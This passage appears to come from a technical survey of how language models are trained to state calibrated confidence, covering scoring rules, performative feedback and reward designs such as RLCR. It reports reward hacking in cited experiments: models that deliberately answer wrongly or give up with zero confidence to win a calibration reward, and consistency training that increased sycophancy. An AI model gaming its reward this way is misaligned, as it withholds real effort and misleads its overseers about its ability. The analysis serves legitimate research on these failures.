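When b is below one half, L(q) is bowl-shaped, and the best report often lies strictly between 0 and 1. L(q) becomes dome-shaped when b is above one half, so the best report is always 0 or 1. In the last row, the honest report is at the top of the dome, where the slope is zero and the score is worst. Retraining would still converge to that report because b is below 1.

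### Why this is the usual case

The problem affects every strictly proper score, not only the Brier score. Under any such score, the expected score of an honest report is a strictly convex function of the true probabilities, so for any moderate distribution, an honest report of some more extreme one scores better. Oesterheld and colleagues use this to prove that every strictly proper score can favor a dishonest report over an honest one when the report affects the outcome. Their proof begins with a perfectly self-fulfilling world, where the true probabilities always match the report, so every report is honest and some extreme report scores strictly better than any given moderate one. They then weaken the feedback slightly, so that only the moderate report remains honest. The scores barely change, so the extreme report still scores better.

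That proof constructs a special case, but a second theorem shows that the problem is typical. If the feedback function is drawn at random from a smooth distribution, then with probability 1 no report strictly inside the range is both honest and optimal. For the Brier score on a single question, the formula above implies that an honest report between 0 and 1 can be optimal only if b(1 − 2q) is zero, which requires either a confidence of exactly one half or no local feedback.

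Some feedback functions have several honest reports, and some of these score better than others. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of a newspaper's AI that forecasts the probability of a bank run, where readers withdraw their money if the forecast is high. With their formula, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 each match the probability of a run after readers see them. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 have an expected Brier score of 0.09, which is better than the 0.24 for 0.6. All three inform readers equally well, but a forecaster choosing among them by score would never choose 0.6.

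### How large the error can be

For the Brier score with linear feedback, setting the slope to zero gives the error of any best report between 0 and 1:

|q − p| = |b| × |q − ½|.

The error is therefore at most half the feedback strength b. With b = 0.2, the best-scoring confidence can be wrong by up to 10 percentage points. This agrees with the general bound of Oesterheld and colleagues, which also covers nonlinear feedback and other scores. They also show that, for a single Brier-scored confidence, the best-scoring report differs from the honest report by at most b/(2(1 − b)) when b is between 0 and 1.

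In their simulations with two outcomes and linear feedback, the largest errors matched the bounds up to a feedback strength of b = 0.5. Beyond that, the error shrank because the report could go no further than 0 or 1, while stronger feedback moved the success rate closer to the report. At b = 0.9, the error was at most 5 percentage points. A small calibration error therefore doesn't show that the report is near the original honest value, since the feedback may have moved the success rate toward the report instead.

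The size of the error depends on the score. For a single probability, their bound is about 0.22b under the logarithmic score and 0.5b under the Brier score. In the worked example, the best report under the logarithmic score is about 0.054, and the success rate is then 0.127. This is better than reporting 0, but it still understates the success rate by more than half.

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasts over five outcomes with 948 random linear feedback functions. The average Euclidean distance between the best-scoring forecast and the distribution it produced was 0.10. This error correlated more strongly with the honest forecast's distance from a uniform distribution (0.41) than with the strength of the feedback (0.31). The simulations calculated the best-scoring forecast directly, so they show how large an error the incentive could cause, but not whether a trained model would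 find that forecast.

### Two outcomes and more than two

With only two outcomes, a score can be designed to make the error as small as desired, provided the feedback strength has a known limit. Oesterheld and colleagues use incentives that grow exponentially with the reported probability q. If the incentives grow as exp(Kq) and the feedback is linear with slope b, the error is |b|/K wherever the best report lies between 0 and 1.

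The drawback is a very uneven incentive. K must be 50 to keep the error within one percentage point when b is 0.5. A small mistake near two thirds then lowers the score about 4,000 times as much as the same mistake near one half. A model trained on this score could become accurate in one part of the scale but not in another. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with a comparable guarantee has this flaw, and that the imbalance grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

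With three or more outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for every feedback function of a given strength. When feedback is weak, the smallest error that a score can guarantee grows at least in proportion to the feedback strength. The proof relies on the fact that, with the extra outcomes, a forecaster can move from the honest forecast to another distribution that would score equally well if it were honest, and lose almost no score by doing so. If that shift makes the outcome more predictable, the false forecast can score better than the honest one.

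The number of possible outcomes matters when choosing a calibration target. A stated probability of being correct has only two outcomes, right and wrong, so the exponential scores could in principle ensure that honest confidence scores best. A report of the full answer distribution usually covers three or more, as in the earlier arithmetic example, and the impossibility result then applies.

### Scoring the gap alone

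The incentive to misreport comes from the term p(1 − p), so one remedy is to remove that term from the score. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proves that conventional proper scores generally fail when forecasts affect outcomes, and proposes scoring a forecast by an unbiased estimate of the divergence between it and the distribution it produces.

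For the Brier score this divergence is (q − p)², and two samples are enough to estimate it. The model states q and then produces two independent answers, with outcomes y₁ and y₂ equal to 1 if correct and 0 if wrong. The product (q − y₁)(q − y₂) has expected value (q − p)². In the worked example, the expected penalty is now 0.01 for reporting 0 and zero for reporting 0.2. This remedy suits confidence training unusually well because a language model can answer the same question repeatedly, whereas a weather forecaster sees each day only once.

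Boeken and colleagues also consider conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability for each way that people or systems might respond to the forecast. For example, a model could give two chances of success, one if it checks its work and one if it doesn't. If the forecasts affect the answer only by changing whether the model checks, neither chance depends on them, so a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist. But an honest forecast still may not score best, because the forecasts can influence whether the model checks.

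*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) gives an example in which dishonesty improves a forecaster's expected score. A decision-maker chooses between two actions, one with a 50% chance of success and the other with 25%. Under the logarithmic score, an honest forecaster expects a loss of 0.69. A forecaster who claims that the better action has only a 20% chance steers the decision-maker to the worse one. That action's outcome is easier to predict because it will probably fail, so the expected loss falls to 0.56.

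Hudson shows that competition can remove this incentive. If each forecaster's score is measured against the average score of its rivals on the same outcome, a more predictable outcome helps them all equally, so nobody gains by causing it. The proof assumes that forecasts affect the outcome only through the chosen action. When the report changes the success rate directly, competition helps less. In the linear case, subtracting the score of a rival that reports the honest value q* leaves a penalty of (1 − 2b)(q − q*)², so honesty scores best only if b is below one half.

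### Which solution does training seek?

An expert who knows the feedback function can calculate the best report. A language model gets its reports from training, which changes parameters θ that determine both the stated confidence and the success rate. The gradient of the expected Brier score with respect to θ has two parts:

2(q − p) ∂q/∂θ + (1 − 2q) ∂p/∂θ.

The first part moves the report towards the success rate, and the second moves the success rate towards whichever outcome the report gives the higher probability. The conclusions below are derived from this formula and supported by related theorems, but they are not findings from experiments on language models.

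Fine-tuning on measured frequencies keeps only the first part of the gradient, because it fits the confidence to a stored success rate that the update treats as fixed (a blocked gradient). The update is zero when q equals p, so training targets stability. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such updates converge to an honest forecast from nearby starting points if the feedback near that forecast is weak enough.

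A policy gradient, the standard tool of reinforcement learning, keeps both parts of the gradient because it makes every word of a high-reward response more likely, including the answer. If the reward is the negative Brier score, the expected update follows the full gradient, so training moves the model toward the best expected score. When confidence is below one half, the part of the gradient that changes the answer makes correct answers less likely, unless the reward also includes a large enough bonus for correctness.

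The same score and the same samples can lead to different solutions, depending on how the program calculates the update. Suppose a model states a confidence of q = 0.2 and then answers wrongly. With the blocked gradient, the program differentiates (q − 0)² with respect to q and treats the wrong answer as given. Alternatively, it can treat the score as a reward for stating 0.2 and compare it with the rewards that followed other confidences. Those rewards include any effect of the confidence on the answer. Oesterheld and colleagues compare the same two methods for forecasting systems in general.

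It also matters whether the model states its confidence before or after its answer. If the confidence comes first, policy-gradient training can reinforce low confidence because it leads to more predictable failure, which is the incentive b(1 − 2q) from the worked example. If the confidence comes last, it can't affect the answer already written, and the incentive towards predictable outcomes acts only through the reward on the answer's words. Rewarding those words separately for correctness, as Ma and colleagues do, removes that direct incentive.

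Real training takes finite steps from a limited number of samples, so it may never reach the solution that its gradient points to. Policy-gradient training learns only from the confidences the model outputs. If the model outputs 0.2 every time, training gets no sample showing that 0 would score better. Training can also stop at a local optimum even when a very different confidence would score higher.

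Because the confidence and the answers share weights, even a blocked gradient can change the answers. For a very small step on one question, the success rate changes by b times the change in confidence, where

b = (∂p/∂θ · ∂q/∂θ) / ‖∂q/∂θ‖².

Feedback strength here measures how much the two gradients overlap. When the confidence matches the success rate, the expected update is zero, so the side effect disappears. But questions can still affect one another, so training doesn't fit the simpler special case that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* calls outcome performativity, where each prediction affects only its own outcome.

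Blocking the gradient also does not prevent selection at other stages. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a search over training settings can favour settings that exploit the feedback if it ranks them by accumulated score. A developer who trains with blocked gradients and then keeps the version with the lowest Brier score applies the same kind of pressure. Hudson adds that a model could learn to search possible predictions for the one with the best expected score, or that a model trained entirely on historical data could begin to exploit its influence only after deployment.

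### Closing the gap from either side

Even a score that measures nothing except the gap between confidence and success rate leaves open which of the two should move. If a model states 0.3 and answers correctly 60% of the time, it can become calibrated by raising its confidence to 0.6 or by answering correctly half as often. For the squared gap (q − p)², the full gradient is

2(q − p)(∂q/∂θ − ∂p/∂θ),

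so training with it pushes both quantities towards each other. The two directions are not equally easy. A model can always give more wrong answers, but it can give more correct ones only if it has the ability.

Pres and colleagues place this problem in a wider setting in a position paper arguing that developers should train language models for self-consistency, meaning that a model's responses should fit together across related prompts. They argue that standard training, which judges each response separately, misses faults that appear only when responses are compared, such as a model changing its answer to suit the user's stated opinion. They propose a general objective that scores groups of prompts and responses together. They also argue that existing models could supply much of the training signal, because judging whether two responses agree is much easier than producing consistent responses.

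They separate objectives that change a model's self-descriptions to fit its behaviour from objectives that change its behaviour to fit those descriptions. They expect progress on either to help the other, since a better-aligned model should be easier to explain and a more explainable one easier to control. This is a conjecture, and it could fail for calibration, because lowering a model's success rate to match an underconfident report would make the report accurate but the model worse.

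Calibration is one of their case studies, and they class it as self-description. The model states its probability of success before answering, then produces N answers, and a proper scoring rule compares the stated probability with the share that are correct. If that rule is the squared difference, its expected value is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p)/N.

Averaging over N answers therefore divides the incentive for predictable outcomes by N. With ten answers in the worked example, the best report is 0.13 and produces a success rate of 0.17, so the error is a third of what it was with one answer.

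Training can still change the answers even if the task is called self-description, because the general objective averages over everything the model generates. Which responses change depends on the optimization method. Pres and colleagues describe policy gradients, which they compare to a cooperative game in which every response is a player, and one-sided updates, which change one response while treating the other as fixed. Calibration needs one-sided updates, with the success rate treated as fixed during each update.

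They acknowledge that a model can satisfy a consistency objective with useless behaviour, such as becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself. The equivalent in calibration is a model that fails every question and always reports 0, which scores perfectly. Their remedy is to combine consistency training with ordinary training for helpfulness, or to do the consistency training afterwards with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Either measure discourages useless solutions, but how well it protects the success rate depends on how strongly the added objective rewards correct answers.

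Experiments on other behaviours show that consistency training can reinforce bad behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately trained faults into language models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and applied seven consistency methods to the resulting 108 models. The methods generally reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. But they more often increased sycophancy, here meaning that a model confirms a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy, depending on the method.

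Africa and Mani prove a rule for methods that generate several responses and keep the one with the highest consistency score. If higher-scoring responses are more likely to show the fault, selection increases the fault, and choosing from more candidates strengthens the effect. If they are less likely to show it, selection reduces it. In practice, selection explained only part of the results. Much of the reduction in the less stable faults came from fine-tuning the models on their own responses without selection.

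These experiments tested conduct rather than stated confidence, and the researchers had put faults in the models, so the results don't show how often calibration training would lower a success rate to match a report. But they do show that the direction of change can depend on which behaviour was more stable before training, so a developer can't infer from closer agreement that the right one changed. Developers can check this for calibration by measuring accuracy separately on each group of questions where confidence and success rate have converged.

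## Which rewards pay a model to answer wrongly?

A model can make its success rate more predictable by answering wrongly on purpose, even when its stated confidence has no effect on its answers. An outside check, such as an answer key, determines which answers are correct, but the model still chooses which answer to give.

If the reward is only the negative Brier score, a model that gives its best answer and states its true probability of being correct, p, receives −p(1 − p) on average. This is −0.24 when p is 0.6. A nonsense answer with a stated confidence of 0 receives 0, the highest possible reward.

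Damani and colleagues tried this reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that they had already trained for correctness. The model's accuracy fell to zero because it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.00, the best possible values. When they excluded the reasoning and answer tokens from the update, accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE was 0.08, but the model's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.53).

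### Adding a reward for correctness

Damani and colleagues' main method, RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards), also gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer. An honest answer then earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. The attempt that succeeds 60% of the time therefore earns 0.36 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer still earns 0.

Their theorem has two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability that the answer is correct. Among answers with calibrated confidence, the expected reward is highest for the one most likely to be correct. Both parts follow from the expected reward for an arbitrary q:

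p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)².

The subtracted square is zero only when q equals p, and p² rises with p.

They also prove a version for any correctness reward r and any proper scoring rule. Let S(q, 1) be the penalty for stating q when the answer is correct, and S(q, 0) the penalty when it is wrong. An honest answer earns

W(p) = rp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0).

If p rises slightly, the honest report rises with it. That shift in the report has no first-order effect on the expected penalty, because the honest report already minimizes it. The slope therefore depends only on the changing odds of being right or wrong:

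W′(p) = r − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)].

A more reliable answer never receives a lower reward if S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) is at most the correctness reward r for every p. For the Brier score, this difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a correctness reward of 1 is just enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite correctness reward is enough over the whole range of p.

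The theorem assumes that the stated confidence can't change p, which fits RLCR because the model writes its confidence after its answer. In the earlier example with p = 0.1 + 0.5q, where the confidence changes p, the expected RLCR reward simplifies to 0.2q. The best report is then 1 instead of 0, although the success rate at that report is only 0.6.

### How much weight can the confidence term carry?

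*Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) adds an accuracy reward for a similar reason, to stop a model from earning its confidence reward by consistently giving the same wrong answer. As in many such methods, the total reward is a weighted sum, so the accuracy reward removes the incentive to answer wrongly only if it is large enough relative to the confidence reward.

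Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and the Brier penalty has weight k. A model that succeeds with probability p and reports p as its confidence earns p − kp(1 − p) on average. With k = 3 this is 3p² − 2p, whose slope, 6p − 2, is positive above p = 1/3, but the total stays negative until p reaches 2/3. A model that is right half the time therefore gains from small improvements, but it earns −0.25 on average and would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0, which earns 0. For any k above 1, the expected reward starts to rise at p = (k − 1)/(2k) and exceeds 0 only when p is above (k − 1)/k.

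The table gives the average reward for honest confidence under four schemes.

| Success rate | Brier score alone | Correctness plus Brier, k = 1 (RLCR) | Correctness plus Brier, k = 3 | Correctness plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| 0.4 | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.32 | −0.27 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.12 | −0.07 |
| 0.8 | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
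| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, an honest attempt beats a certain failure only if it succeeds more than about 65% of the time.

### RLCR on HotpotQA and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B to write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence score. One training set had 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, the source of the multi-paragraph questions mentioned earlier. They removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed. The other set had 15,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. They tested each model on similar questions and on five or six datasets from other domains.

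| Training set and method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, other domains | ECE, other domains | AUROC, other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: untrained | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| HotpotQA: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA: RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics: untrained | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 | 0.53 |
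| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics: RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 | 0.60 |

RLCR shows no sign of deliberate failure here, since its accuracy is within a point of correctness-only training on both tasks. Correctness-only training worsened calibration in other domains, while RLCR improved it, but an average gap of 0.21 to 0.25 between confidence and accuracy is still large. On mathematics, a separate classifier trained to judge the answers matched RLCR's ECE and ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78, but its calibration transferred less well to other domains.

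The reward accounts for most of the improvement. When the HotpotQA model skipped its written analysis at test time, its ECE rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the correctness-only model to write one lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Guo and colleagues used an equivalent reward, and the share of errors with a stated confidence above 0.7, which they classed as strongly overconfident, fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

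One variant of RLCR did produce wrong answers that looked deliberate. Before training the model with RLCR on mathematics, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned it on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. After RLCR, its accuracy in other domains was only 43.8%. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding an instruction not to put arbitrary numbers there raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the loss therefore came from a formatting habit learned in the mathematics training, so a model that reasons correctly and answers wrongly isn't necessarily exploiting its reward.

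### The logarithmic score in practice

Damani and colleagues built a small guessing game, a version of the bandit problem, to test the failure their theorem predicts for the logarithmic score. Five options have unknown probabilities, and the model sees up to five past draws before it predicts the next one. If the model is very unsure, the prompt also allows it to answer −1, which is never correct, with a confidence of 0.

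A model trained with RLCR predicted 34.4% of draws correctly, with an ECE of 0.02. Another, trained with the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, answered −1 with a confidence of 0 on nearly every question, for an accuracy of zero and an ECE of 0.00. This fits the theory, because at a success rate of 34.4% an honest guess earns about −0.30 under the logarithmic scheme and 0.12 under RLCR, while a wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0 under both. However, the prompt described the winning strategy, which made the failure easy to find.

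The same logarithmic reward caused no such collapse on HotpotQA. Accuracy was 59.5% and ECE 0.07, both slightly worse than with RLCR. Damani and colleagues suggest that the outcome depends on the data and the model's size. Their test questions also came with both relevant paragraphs, which raises the expected reward for an honest attempt. Average accuracy on these questions could therefore miss deliberate failures on questions that lack the evidence.

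### The conditions for a safe reward

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, examine rewards in a more general form. A model that states q earns f(q) if its answer is correct and g(q) if it is wrong. They call a reward non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- **Interpretability:** as q rises, f(q) rises and g(q) falls.
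- **Proper scoring:** for every success rate p, the expected reward is highest at q = p.
- **Best effort:** the expected reward for honest confidence rises with the success rate.

Each condition has a weak version that allows ties. Rewarding correctness alone satisfies the weak version, because the reward doesn't depend on confidence and so gives the model no reason to misstate it. Tan and colleagues also prove that proper scoring implies interpretability, so only the other two conditions need checking.

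Their theorem turns the conditions into a test on the two functions. For a stated confidence q and success rate p, the expected reward is pf(q) + (1 − p)g(q). If honesty is always best, the slope of this expression in q must be zero at q = p, which gives

f′(q)/(q − 1) = g′(q)/q.

If h(q) is this shared ratio, the slope of the expected reward is (q − p)h(q). When h is never positive, the expected reward rises until q reaches p and doesn't rise after that, so proper scoring holds. For best effort, the slope of the honest reward is f(p) − g(p), the difference between the rewards for a correct and a wrong answer at that confidence. Since f rises and g falls, this difference is smallest at zero confidence. The remaining requirement is therefore that, at almost no confidence, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

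This is the same requirement as the bound on S(p, 1) − S(p, 0), because any such pair of functions can be written as a fixed correctness reward minus a proper scoring rule. The new theorem makes the requirement easier to check and shows where it fails. If f is below g only at low confidence, the model initially has an incentive to do worse only on questions where its success rate is already low. It could then learn to answer hard questions wrongly while its average accuracy still rises.

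Tan and colleagues also derive these rewards from a quiz. A correct answer earns 1, declining to answer earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), so answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being correct exceeds t. Suppose there are many such quizzes with different thresholds t, and a model that states confidence q answers in every quiz whose threshold is below q. Any non-negative weighting of the quizzes gives a reward that meets the weak conditions, and every reward that meets them has this form, apart from fixed bonuses for right and wrong answers. RLCR corresponds to weights of 2(1 − t), which favour quizzes with smaller penalties. Since an honest model can decline without penalty, greater ability never lowers its expected total.

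Safe rewards can still penalize overconfidence and underconfidence differently. Tan and colleagues test a Brier–log hybrid with f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q). At a success rate of 0.5, overstating confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected reward by 0.055, while understating it by the same amount lowers it by 0.032. With RLCR, the reduction is 0.04 in both cases. In their experiments, models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence less were generally more overconfident.

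### Giving up on hard questions

Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with these and other rewards. Their datasets included BigMath, the harder mathematics set DeepMath-103K, and their own version of HotpotQA with relevant paragraphs removed at random. They used 16 answers to each test question to measure accuracy at each difficulty level.

| Reward | HotpotQA, both paragraphs | HotpotQA, one paragraph | HotpotQA, neither | DeepMath, easiest third | BigMath, hardest third |
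|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
| Brier alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 2 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| RLCR (k = 1) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Brier–log hybrid | 61.1% | 40.0% | 19.2% | 33.1% | 31.7% |

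With k = 2, an honest attempt has a higher expected reward than an answer certain to be wrong only if its chance of success is above one half. On HotpotQA, the relative drop in accuracy was about 16% when both relevant paragraphs were present, 45% when one was missing and 54% when both were missing. This pattern would be expected if the model gives up mainly where it is least likely to succeed. Some responses consisted of an answer such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The logarithmic score, which has a higher threshold of 65%, did more damage.

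The two mathematics datasets fit the threshold less well. On DeepMath the model gave up completely with k = 2, even on the easiest third, where correctness-only training reached 53.1%. Perhaps its success rate was so low early in training that giving up earned more reward before the model had time to improve. On the hardest third of BigMath, accuracy hardly fell, even though it averaged about 32%, well below one half. That average could combine questions the model nearly always gets right with others it nearly always gets wrong, and giving up on the second group would barely lower accuracy.

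The logarithmic score is usable if its weight is small enough for the lowest confidence the model can state, which was 1/202 in these experiments. With a weight of 1/ln 202, about 0.19, the model has no incentive to answer wrongly at any confidence above 1/203, a range that includes every confidence it could state. Training with this weight gave 53.3% accuracy on the easiest third of DeepMath, slightly higher than training on correctness alone.

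### Separating right and wrong answers by a margin

RLCR only just meets the requirement at zero confidence, where a correct answer earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Confidence Dichotomy* that this overlap makes training unstable for agents that use tools. They trained agents to answer questions by searching a copy of Wikipedia, and compared several rewards on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and on SimpleQA Verified, a factual test that was not in the training data. The results below are for a 3-billion-parameter agent.

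| Reward | Natural Questions accuracy | ECE | SimpleQA Verified accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 43.1% | 0.53 | 34.8% | 0.61 |
| RLCR (k = 1) | 22.3% | 0.09 | 21.2% | 0.03 |
| Correctness plus Brier, k = 1/3 | 44.5% | 0.31 | 35.8% | 0.20 |
| Margin-separated reward | 45.5% | 0.30 | 36.6% | 0.19 |

RLCR gave by far the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) but nearly halved accuracy on Natural Questions. A 4-billion-parameter agent's accuracy on the same test fell from 45.7% to 28.5%. A 7-billion-parameter agent's accuracy rose from 61.1% to 65.2% on that test but fell from 40.7% to 24.4% on SimpleQA Verified.

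The margin-separated reward of Xuan and colleagues pays 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a correct answer and −β₂q² for a wrong one, where β₁ and β₂ are positive. Every correct answer earns at least 1 and no wrong answer earns more than 0, so deliberate failure never pays. Whether honest confidence also earns the most is a separate matter. Setting the slope of the expected reward to zero gives the best report:

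q/(1 − q) = (β₁/β₂) × p/(1 − p).

The reward is therefore a proper scoring rule only if β₁ equals β₂. Otherwise, the model earns the most reward by stating its true odds of being right multiplied by β₁/β₂. With β₁ = 1 and β₂ = 2, a model that is right 60% of the time earns the most by stating a probability of 0.43, or 0.75 if the values are reversed.

If both constants equal β, the reward simplifies to 1 + β for a correct answer, minus β times the Brier score. Dividing by 1 + β gives a correctness reward of 1 and a Brier weight of β/(1 + β), which is always below 1. With β = 0.5, the margin-separated reward is exactly 1.5 times the k = 1/3 reward in the table. In the proper case, then, it is a rescaled RLCR with a smaller weight on the confidence term, which may explain why the last two rows are so similar.

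### The best policy and the path to it

The accuracy losses with RLCR in the search experiments don't contradict its theorem. The theorem identifies the policy with the highest expected reward, assuming the model can lower its confidence to the honest level. Training starts from the confidence the model already states and may never reach that policy.

Policy-gradient training learns only from the responses a model samples, so a model that never answers "Unknown" with a confidence of 0 can't learn that this answer is rewarded. That may be why the logarithmic score failed immediately in the guessing game, where the prompt offered such an answer, but not in the HotpotQA run.

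Even under a safe reward, an overconfident model can get a higher reward by giving up. If it states confidence q and is right with probability p, its average reward under RLCR is q(2p − q), which is negative whenever p is below q/2. At a stated confidence of 0.9, an attempt beats a certain failure only if it succeeds more than 45% of the time. With a Brier weight of 1/3, the threshold is about 21%. Before reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter agent of Xuan and colleagues answered 34.3% of Natural Questions correctly when prompted to search, and its average confidence on a set of wrong answers was 0.90. Its accuracy was therefore between the two thresholds, and it collapsed under RLCR but not under the lighter weight.

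This calculation can't be the whole explanation. Before training, Damani and colleagues' model was right only 39.7% of the time on HotpotQA and was severely overconfident, yet RLCR raised its accuracy to 62.1%. The Brier–log hybrid is strictly non-hackable, but in Tan and colleagues' experiments, training with it gave 33.1% accuracy on the easiest third of DeepMath, compared with 53.1% for correctness-only training. Ma and colleagues report that the gradients for accuracy and calibration conflict, so they train the two separately. An overconfident model can avoid the penalty either by stating less confidence or by making fewer real attempts, and the theorems don't determine which it will learn first.

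## How should the target be refreshed while the model improves?

Training can also correct a model's confidence without a calibration reward, by teaching the model to state its measured success rate. That rate changes as the model's answers improve. The training program can measure it once, from a saved snapshot of the model, or keep measuring the current version. With a fixed sampling budget, measuring more often leaves fewer answers for each measurement.

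### Lag and sampling error

Suppose a model's success rate on a question rises steadily from 0.4 to 0.7 over 300 training steps. A target measured only at the start is 0.15 too low on average and 0.3 too low by the end. If the target is measured again every 100 steps, it is only 0.05 too low on average and at most 0.1 too low, just before each refresh.

For a single question, sampling error is a larger problem than lag. With eight answers and a success rate of 0.5, the standard error is √(0.25/8), or about 0.18, more than three times the average lag of 0.05. But sampling errors go in both directions, so they largely cancel when one model learns from many questions. Averaged over 1,000 questions, the standard error is below 0.006. Lag pushes every target in the same direction, so its average stays at 0.05 however many questions there are.

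The table divides a budget of 24 answers per question into equal batches, spaced evenly over the 300 steps. If the success rate rises by d between batches, the mean squared lag is d²/3. The sampling variance is about 0.25 divided by the batch size. The last column assumes that the model learns from 100 similar questions at once, which divides the sampling variance by 100.

| Batches | Answers per batch | Mean squared lag | Sampling variance | Total, one question | Total, 100 similar questions |
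|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 0.0300 | 0.0104 | 0.0404 | 0.0301 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.0075 | 0.0208 | 0.0283 | 0.0077 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.0033 | 0.0313 | 0.0346 | 0.0036 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.0005 | 0.0833 | 0.0838 | 0.0013 |
| 24 | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.2500 | 0.2501 | 0.0026 |

For a single question, two batches of twelve give the smallest error. With 100 similar questions, eight batches of three are better. Frequent small measurements therefore suit large training sets, if the loss function averages the noisy targets. The calculation also assumes that the success rate rises for reasons unrelated to the confidence training. If that training changes the answers, each refresh is also a round of the retraining process described earlier, and whether that process converges depends on how strong the feedback is.

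### Why a teacher that has seen the solution is overconfident

Zhang and colleagues use refreshed targets in Calibration-Aware On-Policy Distillation (CaOPD). In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response, a teacher model gives its own probabilities for each token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In the versions they study, the student and teacher are the same model, but the teacher's prompt contains extra information. Self-Distillation Fine-Tuning (SDFT) adds a worked demonstration from the dataset, and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) adds a successful answer the model has just produced.

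Each response ends with a stated confidence, so the student learns the teacher's confidence along with its reasoning, although only the teacher has seen a solution.

Zhang and colleagues analyse the problem in three propositions. Let X be the question, Z the extra help, μ(X) the student's success rate and μ_T(X, Z) the teacher's. In the first proposition, Z carries information about correctness that X lacks, so no function of X alone can reproduce μ_T(X, Z). The best prediction of μ_T from X, in squared error, is μ(X), and the remaining error is the variance of μ_T across different kinds of help.

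The second concerns entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If A is the reasoning and answer, then

H(A | X, Z) = H(A | X) − I(A; Z | X),

where I is the information that Z adds about A. Informative help therefore makes the teacher's responses less varied on average. Training minimizes the reverse KL divergence, which heavily penalizes the student for giving probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. They argue that this narrows the student's distribution too and leads it to state more extreme confidence.

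The third proposition is that a confidence target based on the teacher is too high for the student on average, because developers choose to give the teacher help that raises its success rate.

These results are weaker than they may appear. The first assumes that the teacher's success rate, averaged over the possible help, equals the student's, while the third assumes that it is higher. If the student solves 40% of such questions and the teacher 95%, the best prediction of the teacher's success is 0.95, not μ(X). The third conclusion also does little more than restate its assumption. The second result proves only that the teacher's responses vary less, so experiments are needed to test whether the student ends up stating higher confidence.

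Zhang and colleagues tested SDFT and SDPO on Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, using chemistry questions and a tool-use task in which the model must choose the right software function and inputs. Average confidence rose in all eight comparisons with the models before this training. With SDFT, Qwen3-8B reached an average confidence of 0.97 on chemistry while answering 49.1% of questions correctly. In their figures, the gap between average confidence and accuracy narrowed in every comparison because accuracy rose more than confidence, although they describe the results as worsening overconfidence. For Qwen3-8B on chemistry, SDFT reduced the gap from 58.7 to 48.1 percentage points.

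### How CaOPD sets its target

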